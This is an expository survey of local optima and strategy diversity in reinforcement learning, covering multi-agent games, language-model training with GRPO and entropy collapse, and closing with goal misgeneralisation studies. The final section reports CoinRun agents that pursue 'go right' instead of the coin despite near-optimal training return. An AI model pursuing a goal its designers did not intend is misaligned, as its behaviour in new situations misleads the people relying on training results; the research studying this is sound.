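In larger games, the method writes the reward as a weighted sum of a few events. In Monster-Hunt, a grid game, the events and their true weights are catching the monster together (5), eating an apple (2) and meeting the monster alone (−2). The method draws several sets of weights, trains a pair of agents on each, selects the pair that does best under the true weights, and continues training that pair under them. In this game, it consistently produced a higher payoff than ordinary policy gradient, shared rewards, parallel runs or several exploration methods.

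The gap was also large in a two-agent version of the online game Agar.io, where players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two agents can surround prey together, but the larger agent may then eat its partner. With no penalty for lost mass, parallel runs of ordinary policy gradient earned an average reward of 3.3, while reward randomisation followed by further training earned 8.9. The best pair had trained with no reward for eating the partner. These agents hunted together and took turns giving each other part of their mass.

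The runs with ordinary rewards therefore ended well below a return that the same agents could achieve, which is evidence that the strategies differ in return as well as in behaviour. However, each result comes from only three seeds, and the method requires a designer who can list the events that matter.

### Training on what earlier policies would not do

Zhou and colleagues designed *Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (RSPO) to find different strategies without changing the game's rewards. It trains policies one after another, starting with an ordinary PPO policy. Each later policy π should maximise the return J(π) while differing from every earlier policy π₁, π₂, … by at least a threshold δ.

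The measure of difference is the cross-entropy,

D(π, πⱼ) = E[−Σₜ log πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)],

where the average runs over trajectories of the new policy. It is large when the new policy takes actions that the earlier one would rarely take. Zhou and colleagues decided against the more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals this cross-entropy minus the new policy's own entropy. Maximising it would push the new policy towards certainty, and so towards committing too early.

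A simple way to enforce the difference is to add D to the reward as a bonus. But a bonus on every trajectory reshapes the landscape, so training may settle at a point that is not a local optimum of J. RSPO instead filters the trajectories. For each trajectory τ, it computes

NLL(τ; πⱼ) = −Σₜ log πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ),

and accepts τ only if this is at least δ for every earlier policy. Accepted trajectories count with their ordinary rewards, and rejected ones count as zero:

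J_filter(π) = E[φ(τ) Σₜ γᵗrₜ], with φ(τ) = 1 if τ is accepted and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an earlier Monster-Hunt policy takes its preferred move with probability 0.9 and each of the other four with probability 0.025. A 50-step trajectory that always takes the preferred move scores about 5, while a completely random policy scores about 149. Zhou and colleagues set δ to a fixed fraction of the random policy's score. They used 0.6 for this game, so δ is about 89. To reach δ, a new trajectory needs at least 24 moves that the earlier policy would rarely make.

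Early in training, the filter may reject nearly every trajectory and leave the agent with nothing to learn from. RSPO therefore gives rejected trajectories an *intrinsic reward*, which the algorithm generates itself. There are two kinds. The first, −log πⱼ(a | s), encourages actions that are unlikely under the earlier policy. The second is the squared prediction error, (f(s, a) − r)², of a network f trained on the earlier policy's experience to predict rewards. This error tends to be large in situations that the earlier policy rarely encountered. Once the filter accepts every trajectory, both intrinsic rewards disappear and the agent trains on the original return.

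Even then, the final policy need not be a local optimum. The best policy at least δ away from the first may lie just beyond that distance, where reward still rises towards the first policy. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that a suitable δ often avoids it. One could check by removing the distance constraint and training further, since such a policy would move back towards the first. Tang and colleagues do something similar when they finish by training under the original rewards.

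The theory behind RSPO also doesn't cover the search for inferior optima, such as the apple strategy, which its experiments include. The proof that filtering finds a new best policy under a strict version of the constraint assumes that several policies tie for the highest return and are at least δ apart. It also assumes that rewards are never negative, since otherwise an agent could gain by having its trajectories rejected.

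### Games where the strategies can be counted

In *4-Goals*, one agent starts in the centre of an area with four landmarks and earns a reward when it reaches any of them. RSPO found all four strategies within four iterations in every version of the task, even without intrinsic rewards. An earlier method, which compares policies by the states they visit, found all four strategies in four of five runs when the landmarks were fixed, but did no better than ordinary policy gradient with restarts when their positions were random.

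In the hardest version, landmarks with higher rewards are smaller. The largest is twice the normal size and gives a reward of 1, while the smallest is a quarter of the normal size and gives 1.3. In the main comparison, only RSPO learned to reach the smallest landmark. Zhou and colleagues separately tested an evolutionary method that was given the identity of the nearest landmark. Even with this information, its best reward was 0.98, compared with 1.30 for RSPO.

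The two versions are different kinds of evidence. When the positions are fixed, the four landmarks are equally far away and give the same reward. An agent that goes to one of them with probability p and to another with probability 1 − p earns the same return for every p, so the strategies can belong to one connected set of equally good policies. In the hardest version, an agent that always goes to the largest landmark earns 77% of the best reward. The agent gains nothing by heading for a smaller landmark until it can hit that landmark reliably, much as the two-move agent gained nothing by opening with B before it had learned to follow with B.

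Monster-Hunt has a larger gap between good and bad strategies. Over 20 iterations, RSPO found four types:

- both agents pick apples;
- both wait for the monster in a corner;
- both wait at an edge;
- both stay together and chase the monster, which earns the most.

Ordinary policy gradient, restarted 20 times, found only the apple strategy, as did a method that rewards visits to unfamiliar states. Tang and colleagues' reward randomisation found the chase strategy but never the edge strategy. RSPO failed to find the chase strategy when it used only the bonus for unusual actions, because many ways of waiting take different actions but earn similar rewards.

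The 20 failures are more than we would expect from the one-choice table. If restarts spread the hunting probabilities evenly, about 37% should succeed, and the chance of 20 failures in a row would be about one in ten thousand. A likely explanation is that new policy networks all begin with nearly random movement, so different seeds start from almost the same behaviour.

The waiting strategies may also not all be stable local optima. Tang and colleagues report that training on altered rewards often produced agents that waited in a corner and did not always produce the chase. Yet the whole procedure always ended with the chase, so further training under the true rewards must sometimes have turned a poorer strategy into the best one. They suggest that noise in the gradient may help agents escape the poorer strategy.

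The other grid game, *Escalation*, has a series of equilibria. Two agents earn 1 each for every step they take together onto a moving light. If only one steps on it after L joint steps, that agent loses 0.9L. If we ignore later rewards, another step is worthwhile only if the partner will also take it with probability above 0.9L/(1 + 0.9L). This threshold is 47% after one joint step and 90% after ten, so an agent that expects its partner to stop at a given point has a reason to stop there too.

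RSPO learned to cooperate throughout the episode on its second iteration, while ordinary policy gradient never found a cooperative equilibrium. Over ten iterations, RSPO found an average of 7.7 different equilibria. The evolutionary method found ten, but Zhou and colleagues had set it to measure behaviour by the number of joint steps, which identifies each equilibrium exactly.

### Robots and StarCraft

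In simulated robots and the video game StarCraft II, nobody can list the local optima in advance. For the robots, Zhou and colleagues used a score called *population diversity*. They calculated the similarity between every pair of policies, from 1 for identical policies to near 0 for very different ones. The score is the determinant of the matrix of these similarities. For two policies with similarity k, it is 1 − k². For a group of any size, it is 0 if any two policies are identical and approaches 1 as all the policies become very different from each other.

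With five policies per group, RSPO scored 0.36 on HalfCheetah, while ordinary restarts scored 0.03 and the next best method scored 0.28. On Walker, RSPO scored 0.96 and restarts scored 0.19. But a high score can mean little, since on the humanoid robot restarts alone reached 0.965 and nearly all the other methods scored above 0.99.

Later policies also tended to earn less.

| Robot | Return of first policy | Return of fifth policy | Fifth as share of first |
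|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,343 | 1,194 | 51% |
| Hopper | 1,741 | 841 | 48% |
| Walker | 1,668 | 1,040 | 62% |
| Humanoid | 3,146 | 2,707 | 86% |

Zhou and colleagues interpret these policies as diverse local optima. If so, some of these optima are clearly worse than others. But the same returns and diversity scores could come from policies that would still improve without the constraint or with more training.

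On a hard StarCraft II map, two large walking machines face 64 small enemies. RSPO produced six different ways of winning in six iterations, which Zhou and colleagues counted by watching recordings. In one, both machines fight from a corner. In another, one machine blocks a mountain pass and draws the enemies' attacks while its partner shoots from a distance. The median win rate was 98.4%, so most of these strategies, unlike the apple strategy, lose little performance.

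The diversity score failed on this map. Policies from ordinary restarts looked identical to a human viewer but scored 0.981 out of 1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that small differences in timing caused this. A unit that attacks and then moves looks the same as one that moves and then attacks, but the two policies assign very different probabilities to actions at each step. Zhou and colleagues therefore judged diversity by watching the games, which catches the differences people care about but depends on the viewer's judgement.

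### Measuring how far apart the states are

Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, argue that such scores are flawed because they ignore the distance between the situations that policies reach. In their example from a football simulator, an idle player far from the ball can take random actions without affecting the attack, yet the policies would score as very different on a measure based on actions.

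The same problem appears on a small grid where an agent must travel four squares right and four down. Routes A and B both alternate between the two moves, but A starts by going right and B by going down. Route C goes all the way right before going down. A and B take different moves at all eight steps, while A and C differ at only four. But A and B are never more than one diagonal step apart. Summed over the eight steps, the distance between their positions is about 5.7 squares, compared with 8.5 for A and C.

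Comparing which states the policies visit is also not enough, because two routes that share no squares count as completely different whether they run side by side or along opposite edges. Fu and colleagues therefore reward a new policy for reaching states that are far from those of earlier policies. One version of their method, SIPO, uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least average distance we would have to move one policy's states to match the other's distribution. The weight of this reward rises while the policy is too similar to an earlier one and falls once it is different enough.

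For football, they counted strategies by the routes along which players passed the ball. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Scenario | Policies trained | SIPO with Wasserstein distance | RSPO | Ordinary restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender | 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Counter-attack | 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Corner kick | 4 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Ordinary restarts did better than RSPO in two of the three scenarios, but RSPO did better in Monster-Hunt. Fu and colleagues report that training ten policies in the first scenario produced 5.7 strategies with SIPO and 2.3 with RSPO, but they give no figure for restarts. So different seeds can lead to different strategies in one game and to the same poor strategy in another.

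The measure of distance explains only part of SIPO's advantage. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with RSPO's cross-entropy but kept the rest of SIPO, the counts were 2.7, 2.3 and 1.7. When they kept the state distance but enforced it by filtering trajectories, the counts fell to 1.3, 1.0 and 1.0. In these experiments, the method of enforcing the difference mattered more than the method of measuring it. Measuring distance between states also requires choosing which features to compare. Fu and colleagues assume direct access to quantities such as players' positions, and a poor description of the state could hide a real difference.

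They also argue that training policies one at a time can achieve at least the same total return as choosing the whole set together, if the required separation is halved. Suppose every pair in the best set of M policies is at least δ apart, and we train policies in sequence, requiring a separation of only δ/2. Each policy we have already chosen can be within δ/2 of at most one member of the best set, because two members that close to it would be less than δ apart. After choosing i policies, we have therefore ruled out at most i members of the best set, so the next policy can do at least as well as the best member that remains.

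The result assumes that each training run finds the best allowed policy and that the measure is a true distance. RSPO's cross-entropy is not a true distance, because it depends on the order of the two policies and need not be zero when they are identical. In practice, joint training can also be harder to optimise. In a simple navigation task with five landmarks, joint training found an average of 2.2 strategies, while sequential training found 4.5.

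### Teams that only work with their own partners

Two solutions can both be optimal and still fail when combined. Suppose two players each choose one of ten signals and earn 1 if they choose the same one. A trained pair that always uses the first signal earns the maximum, as does a pair that always uses the seventh, but a player from the first pair and a player from the second earn nothing together. If every pair settles on a signal at random, two players from separate pairs match only 10% of the time, although every pair's training curve reaches the same maximum.

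Researchers test for this with *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. They often use Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange a limited number of hints. Teams can develop private conventions during training, such as using a colour hint to signal that the partner should play a particular card. Hengyuan Hu and others showed in *Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) that separately trained teams can score well with their own partners and badly with each other's. Later researchers have used this failure to find new strategies. Fu and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Charakorn and others that uses cross-play rewards to measure how different two cooperative policies are.

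Training return cannot show this problem, because it measures each policy only with the partner it trained with. An agent's policy may be part of a global optimum for its own team and still perform very poorly in another.

Tang and colleagues tried to make an agent more flexible by training it with partners that used several of the strategies reward randomisation had found. The agent had to work out how to respond from its partner's behaviour. They then tested it in Monster-Hunt with partners it had not met in training. It averaged 20.9 joint catches and 3.3 apples with a cooperative partner, and 2.7 joint catches and 13.6 apples with a partner that only ate apples. Results were much less consistent with a partner that always walked towards the monster, where joint catches averaged 16.3 with a standard deviation of 19.2 across seeds.

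### Different ways to earn nearly the same return

Fu and colleagues say the consensus in deep learning is that different local optima compute similar functions and therefore have similar losses. The image classifiers that made different mistakes at similar losses are evidence against this view, which is stronger than Ma's hypothesis. Reinforcement learning policies can also behave differently while earning nearly the same return.

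Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) give traffic lights as an example in *Diverse Policy Optimization for Structured Action Space*. Several ways of timing the lights in a road network may produce similar average journey times. A designer who has only one may have trouble when traffic changes elsewhere in the network, so the alternatives are useful even if none is better today.

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, search specifically for alternatives of this kind. Their method makes a set of policies as different as possible while requiring each to earn at least a fraction α of the best return, as estimated from a policy trained only on the task. They describe a policy by the average positions and velocities of its joints, a vector ψ. The objective is

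maximise ½ Σᵢ minⱼ≠ᵢ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖²,

which pushes each policy away from its nearest neighbour. With α = 0.9, a simulated walker learned ten ways to stand, including on both legs, on either leg, and with the other leg lifted forwards or backwards. Lowering α allowed more variety.

If training succeeds in enforcing the constraint, these ten policies all earn close to the best return, so they are not evidence of bad local optima. They may not even be local optima, because a policy that earns 90% of the best return would qualify even if it could easily improve. They may also belong to a single connected region of good policies, as Zeng and colleagues proved for tabular policies under their conditions.

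The same constraint would exclude the most important alternative in a stag hunt. In the one-choice version of Monster-Hunt, collecting apples yields 40% of the reward from joint hunting, so a search with α = 0.9 would discard that strategy. Zhou and colleagues object to such constraints in games because they want to find all the equilibria, including the poor ones, which matter most for the claim about local optima.

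Differences in behaviour can still be valuable when the environment changes. When Zahavy and colleagues altered the walker's body or surroundings, the ten policies, which were nearly equal in the original task, no longer performed equally well. The researchers tried each policy for ten episodes and kept the best one. For small changes, it matched a single policy trained in the usual way. For larger changes, it earned about 1.5 to 2 times as much.

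A search for different strategies can also get stuck. In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) showed that a popular objective, which rewards policies for visiting states from which an observer could tell them apart, can have local maxima. Training may therefore stop at a set of policies that is less diverse than it could be. This means a failed search doesn't prove that no other strategy exists. They add that these local maxima may all be close to the best one, and cite as a precedent the good local optima that researchers have found in deep networks.

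## Reinforcement learning that starts from a language model

Most of the agents in the previous sections began by acting almost at random. Language model developers instead usually start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model, which has already learned to imitate a vast amount of text. The model is the policy, the state is the text so far, an action is the next *token* (a word or word fragment), and a trajectory is a complete answer.

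In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer to a maths problem or runs tests on its code. The program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the training questions.

A random policy would start on an extreme plateau. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ tries. A pretrained model is much more likely to produce a correct answer from the start. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read answers from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. They found that, with enough attempts, the models could produce at least one correct line of reasoning for most problems.

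Pretraining still leaves a plateau on some questions. As with the softmax policies in earlier sections, even the best answer adds almost nothing to the gradient if its probability is tiny. The model therefore improves quickly on questions it sometimes gets right, using methods it already tends to try. Training rarely rewards a better method if the model almost never tries it.

### One training step

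The most common algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). One step for one question works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to the question.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward rᵢ of 0 or 1.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, using the formula that *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) gives as

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

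   where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage Aᵢ and lowers it for those with a negative one.

The group average serves as the baseline. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, and the advantage is about 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so a correct early step becomes less likely if a later mistake makes the answer wrong.

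If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight are right, but then there is little left to learn. With a success rate of 10%, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. At 1% the share is 92%, and at 0.1% it is 99.2%.

The true gradient for such a question is small but not zero, so a group without a correct answer doesn't show that the policy is at a stationary point. Larger groups help, but at a success rate of 0.1% even a group of 64 contains a correct answer only 6% of the time. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses half of the sampling budget to retry failed attempts. The model reads error messages and other feedback, identifies where it went wrong, and tries again from that point. The training data leave out the hints used in the retry, so the model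 learns to produce the corrected steps without them. This improved results by 5% to 52% relative to other methods on agent and maths tasks.

A model can also get better at a question it has never answered correctly, because it uses the same weights for every question. Learning a useful step on an easier question may make its first correct answer to a harder one more likely.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

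Researchers use two measures to see what training has changed. *Pass@1* is the probability that a single answer is correct, averaged over questions. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. For a question with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so at large k it mainly measures how many questions the model can solve at all.

The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose there are only two questions, and training makes the model much more likely to answer the first correctly but reduces its chance of answering the second correctly to almost zero.

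| | Success rate, question 1 | Success rate, question 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 98% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 53% |

The return that training maximises is pass@1, and it has gone up. But the model now does worse on the second question, and it will rarely get a chance to recover because few groups of eight answers will contain a correct one. In an experiment by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training progressed, while pass@256 fell.

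### Entropy collapse

Policy entropy often falls sharply early in this kind of training, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive an approximate formula for the change in entropy in a state s after one update. Under simplifying assumptions, it is proportional to

−E[A(s, a) · L(s, a) · π(a | s)],

where A is the advantage of token a, and L is its log-probability minus the average log-probability in that state. Rewarding a token that is already likely concentrates the policy further, while rewarding a rare token spreads it out. Good pretrained models tend to give high probability to tokens that lead to correct answers, so the first effect usually wins.

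Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found the same relationship in practice. They also fitted a simple curve to the relation between entropy H and performance R,

R = −a·eᴴ + b,

where a and b are constants for a given setup. If a run keeps exchanging entropy for performance along this curve, its ceiling is b − a, which it reaches when H = 0. Leon Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025) reports that across eleven open models, the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, used up 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the performance gain.

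These two percentages are almost redundant, because the curve roughly predicts one from the other. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured an entropy of 0.37 in a model before training. If entropy falls from there to near zero, the curve predicts that the first 73% of the drop comes with 76% of the performance gain. The formula describes how entropy and performance change together, but the fit alone does not show that low entropy causes performance to level off. A model that has learned most of what its training questions can teach would also have low entropy and stop improving.

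A policy with low entropy can still be optimal, since always giving the same correct answer earns the best possible return. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods at two model sizes and found that their final scores did not follow the order of their entropy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training but still scored 61% and 71% on a standard set of maths problems.

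Diversity can also disappear by chance. With binary rewards, an ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, so the mix of correct answers stays the same. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows why sampling upsets this balance. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probability 50% each, and each update raises the probability of the sampled answer by ten percentage points. After the first update, the probabilities are 60% and 40%, so entropy falls whichever answer was sampled, although each answer's probability is still 50% when averaged over the possible draws. Over many updates, one answer tends to take over. All mixes of the two have the same return, so the shape of the landscape doesn't determine which answer survives.

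### Clipping, rounding and AppWorld

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. To limit how far they go, it borrows *clipping* from PPO. For each token it computes the ratio w of the token's new probability to its old one, and stops rewarding further change once w passes 1 + ε_high for a good token or 1 − ε_low for a bad one. Petrenko and colleagues prove that as long as all the ratios stay within these limits,

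(1 − ε_low)H_old ≤ H_new ≤ (1 + ε_high)H_old.

With the usual value of 0.2 for both limits, one batch can remove at most a fifth of the entropy. These losses compound, so ten batches that each removed a fifth would leave 11% of it.

The upper limit mostly restricts rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching its limit. A variant called DAPO therefore raises ε_high to 0.28, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) tested the two limits separately on maths problems and found that removing the upper limit raised entropy, while removing the lower limit reduced it.

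Petrenko and colleagues also traced some entropy collapse to rounding. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format called bfloat16 before computing w. Near −10, bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can change w by about 6%. On average the error makes w too large, so w reaches its upper limit too soon for good tokens and its lower limit too late for bad ones. DAPO was designed to do the opposite. After Petrenko and colleagues fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy in a DAPO run rose instead of collapsing. At least some stalls may therefore have come from numerical error rather than a bad optimum.

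REPO and ADAPO are two methods for holding entropy near its initial level. REPO replaces the advantage A with A − βL, which favours rare tokens when β is positive, and adjusts β as entropy rises or falls. One version of REPO is equivalent to the entropy bonus from the gridworld experiments. ADAPO instead adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit. The main test was AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to complete tasks and automated tests check the outcome. The policy trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy over training. REPO scored higher than GRPO, and ADAPO scored higher than DAPO.

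On AppWorld, avoiding the causes of collapse worked at least as well as correcting for it. The best result came from RLOO, a simpler algorithm than either of these methods. RLOO also compares each answer with its group, but it makes only one update per batch of fresh answers. With RLOO and the more precise number format, a model with 32 billion parameters completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones.

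Cui and colleagues control entropy more selectively. Their Clip-Cov method blocks updates to a small share of tokens that have both high probability and high advantage, and their KL-Cov method penalises changes to such tokens. The *Recipe* page in verl, a library for this kind of training, reports average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Simply adding an entropy bonus made entropy explode and training unstable in experiments by Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), reported in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*.

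### New solutions or sharper old ones

If training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, the starting model limits the policies that training can find. Yue and colleagues argue that this describes current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They compared trained models with their base models on maths, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead with 128 attempts.

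Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's advantage in pass@k. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The trained model's lower entropy explains only part of the gap. When they made its sampling more random to match the base model's entropy, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

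They also estimated how far training falls short of the best achievable return. On held-out problems similar to the training set, the base model's pass@256 exceeded the trained model's pass@1 by 42.6 to 43.9 points across six algorithms. The 2015 view of supervised training rested mainly on agreement between runs, but here the runs agree while apparently falling well short of the best return. The gap is only a rough guide to that return, because a model that finds the right answer once in 256 tries may have no way of recognising it.

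ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for much longer, reached a different conclusion. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises the finding as showing that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model cannot solve even with extensive sampling. Such claims are hard to check when nobody knows exactly what the base model learned in pretraining.

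Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore built a small artificial language in which they controlled the pretraining data. They pretrained a model to rewrite strings one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right symbol. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the model's limit of 256 tokens, so the model needed shortcuts that combined several rules. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts, although its training had not included those two levels.

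At first, training mainly improved the use of single rules. Valid shortcuts that merge a sequence of rules started to spread only after about 5,000 iterations, and overtook single rules at around 12,500. A researcher who stopped at 5,000 would have concluded that training only sharpened existing skills. A comparison method that imitated the model's own successful answers improved faster at first but then levelled off. It copied every step in a successful answer, including invalid ones, whereas GRPO also lowered the probability of steps that were common in failures.

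The shortcuts were new procedures, but they combined rules the model already knew. The artificial language also required these shortcuts, which ordinary maths problems may not. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to simplify logic circuits. After training, the model could solve problems within 16 attempts that it had rarely solved within 1,024 attempts before.

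The evidence for crossovers also needs qualification. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-examined nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. The paper counts a crossover as real only if the trained model is reliably better at some small k and reliably worse at some larger k. Under the usual limits on answer length, only one of the nine models narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for testing several models. Length limits can also bias the comparison in either direction. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for its trained version. The crossover for this pair became statistically clear only at 32,000 tokens.

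With that longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang confirmed crossovers for two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one of them ProRL's, but found no reliable loss for two 7-billion-parameter models. In a separate experiment, four GRPO runs that started from another 1.5-billion-parameter model all fell behind that model at about k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. With supervised fine-tuning, the same model stayed ahead at every k.

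Yang also found that the losses are concentrated in a few problems. The base model solved two problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Training helped with hard problems on average. The loss at large k came from 2% to 3% of the problems the base model had solved, where the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer.

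Both sides can therefore be right about different problems, even for the same model. The newest work has not settled whether training teaches new abilities, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as debated.

### Is the stopping point a local optimum?

Petrenko and colleagues describe entropy collapse as premature convergence to a local optimum, and Cao and colleagues warn that training for accuracy alone may lead to local optima. But entropy and accuracy would also flatten if the policy were on a plateau, had too few useful samples or needed more time. Experiments on the stalled policy could distinguish between these explanations.

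| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too short a run | Continue training unchanged | The return eventually rises |
| Too few samples | Estimate the gradient from far more answers | A small step along the new estimate raises the return |
| Plateau | Train for a while from partly completed correct solutions, then from the beginning again | The return rises and stays higher |
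| Local optimum | Change the weights slightly in many directions, then resume training with large samples | No small change helps, and training returns to the same policy |

Only the first experiment is easy, and it can rule out a local optimum but cannot confirm one. The last experiment is especially hard for a language model, because testing a few random directions gives little information about a space with billions of dimensions.

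Abdulsalam and colleagues come closest to answering this question, though only for their artificial language. During their run, the model found the shortcuts without any change to the method, so its early reliance on single rules was a slow phase of training, not a local optimum.

The experiments with different group sizes are less informative. Yue and colleagues increased the group from 8 to 32 answers, which improved pass@k slightly, and Yang compared groups of 4, 8 and 16. Both experiments changed the group size for a whole training run, rather than taking more samples after the policy stalled. Even 32 answers are few for the hardest questions, because at a success rate of 0.01%, only about one group in 300 contains a correct answer.

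Yang's repeated wrong answers look more like a trap. The trained model still failed on most of these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from. But this tested the finished model, without further training. For one of the two models with a crossover, Yang also excluded problems that appeared in its training data, so that model's failures show how training on other questions generalised, not where gradient ascent on these questions would stop.

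Petrenko and colleagues trained models on one task and then on another. Models trained with GRPO on competition maths then learned AppWorld poorly, while those trained with DAPO or REPO learned it better. The same pattern appeared when AppWorld came first. This suggests that collapsed policies are worse starting points. But if each model kept its original algorithm for the second task, the comparison also reflects differences between the algorithms at that stage. Either way, difficulty learning a new task doesn't show that the policy was at a local optimum of the old one.

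The cause is clearer in one failed run reported in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, where a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on maths problems within 400 steps and stayed near zero. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, so almost none contained a final answer. With nearly every response failing, most updates around the collapse had no differences in reward to learn from. The algorithm therefore had almost no information about how to get back to the much better policy of 400 steps earlier.

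## Which policy is found, and what AI safety arguments infer from it

We cannot tell from a high return which policy an agent has learned, because the return depends only on what the policy does in situations that occur in training. In the two-move example, an agent that always plays BB earns the maximum return of 2 and never opens with A. If something forced it to open with A, we could not predict its second move from its training return.

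AI safety researchers want to predict how a trained system will act in situations its training did not cover, and they often describe this as asking what the system aims at. An agent's *aim* can mean the goal that best predicts its behaviour in new situations, without any claim about what its network represents.

### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. In training it was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same return.

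The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This happened consistently across random seeds. It is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

In another test, the wall at the end of the level was permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so "go right" describes its aim better than "go to the wall". PPO also trains a *critic*, which predicts future reward. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so by going through, the policy moved away from the place its critic rated most highly.

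Two later studies repeated the basic result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained in the default game again ran to the end of the level, but spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for it to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, but it did not seek out the coin and continued past it. A success rate alone can therefore make an agent appear to pursue a goal that it does not have.

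When every training level has its coin at the end, going right is a global optimum of the training return, so a better optimiser can't correct the agent's aim. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by changing the training levels instead, placing the coin at random in just 2% of them.

### How rare the telling cases can be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the case where a few training levels do separate the two goals. If α is the share of such levels and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so its average return is at most α below the best. Training that stops within ε of the best return can therefore produce this policy when α is no larger than ε.

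With α at 1%, such a policy earns within 0.01 of the best return in training. If every level after training separates the goals, it could lose nearly all of the available return. A policy can therefore be close to the global optimum in value while pursuing a completely different goal. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training finds it.

Experiments in three grid worlds suggest that training often produces the wrong goal. In one of these worlds, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the same corner. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one in two of the worlds, and about 1% in the third. Training for much longer helped slightly in the third world, so part of the failure there was unfinished optimisation.

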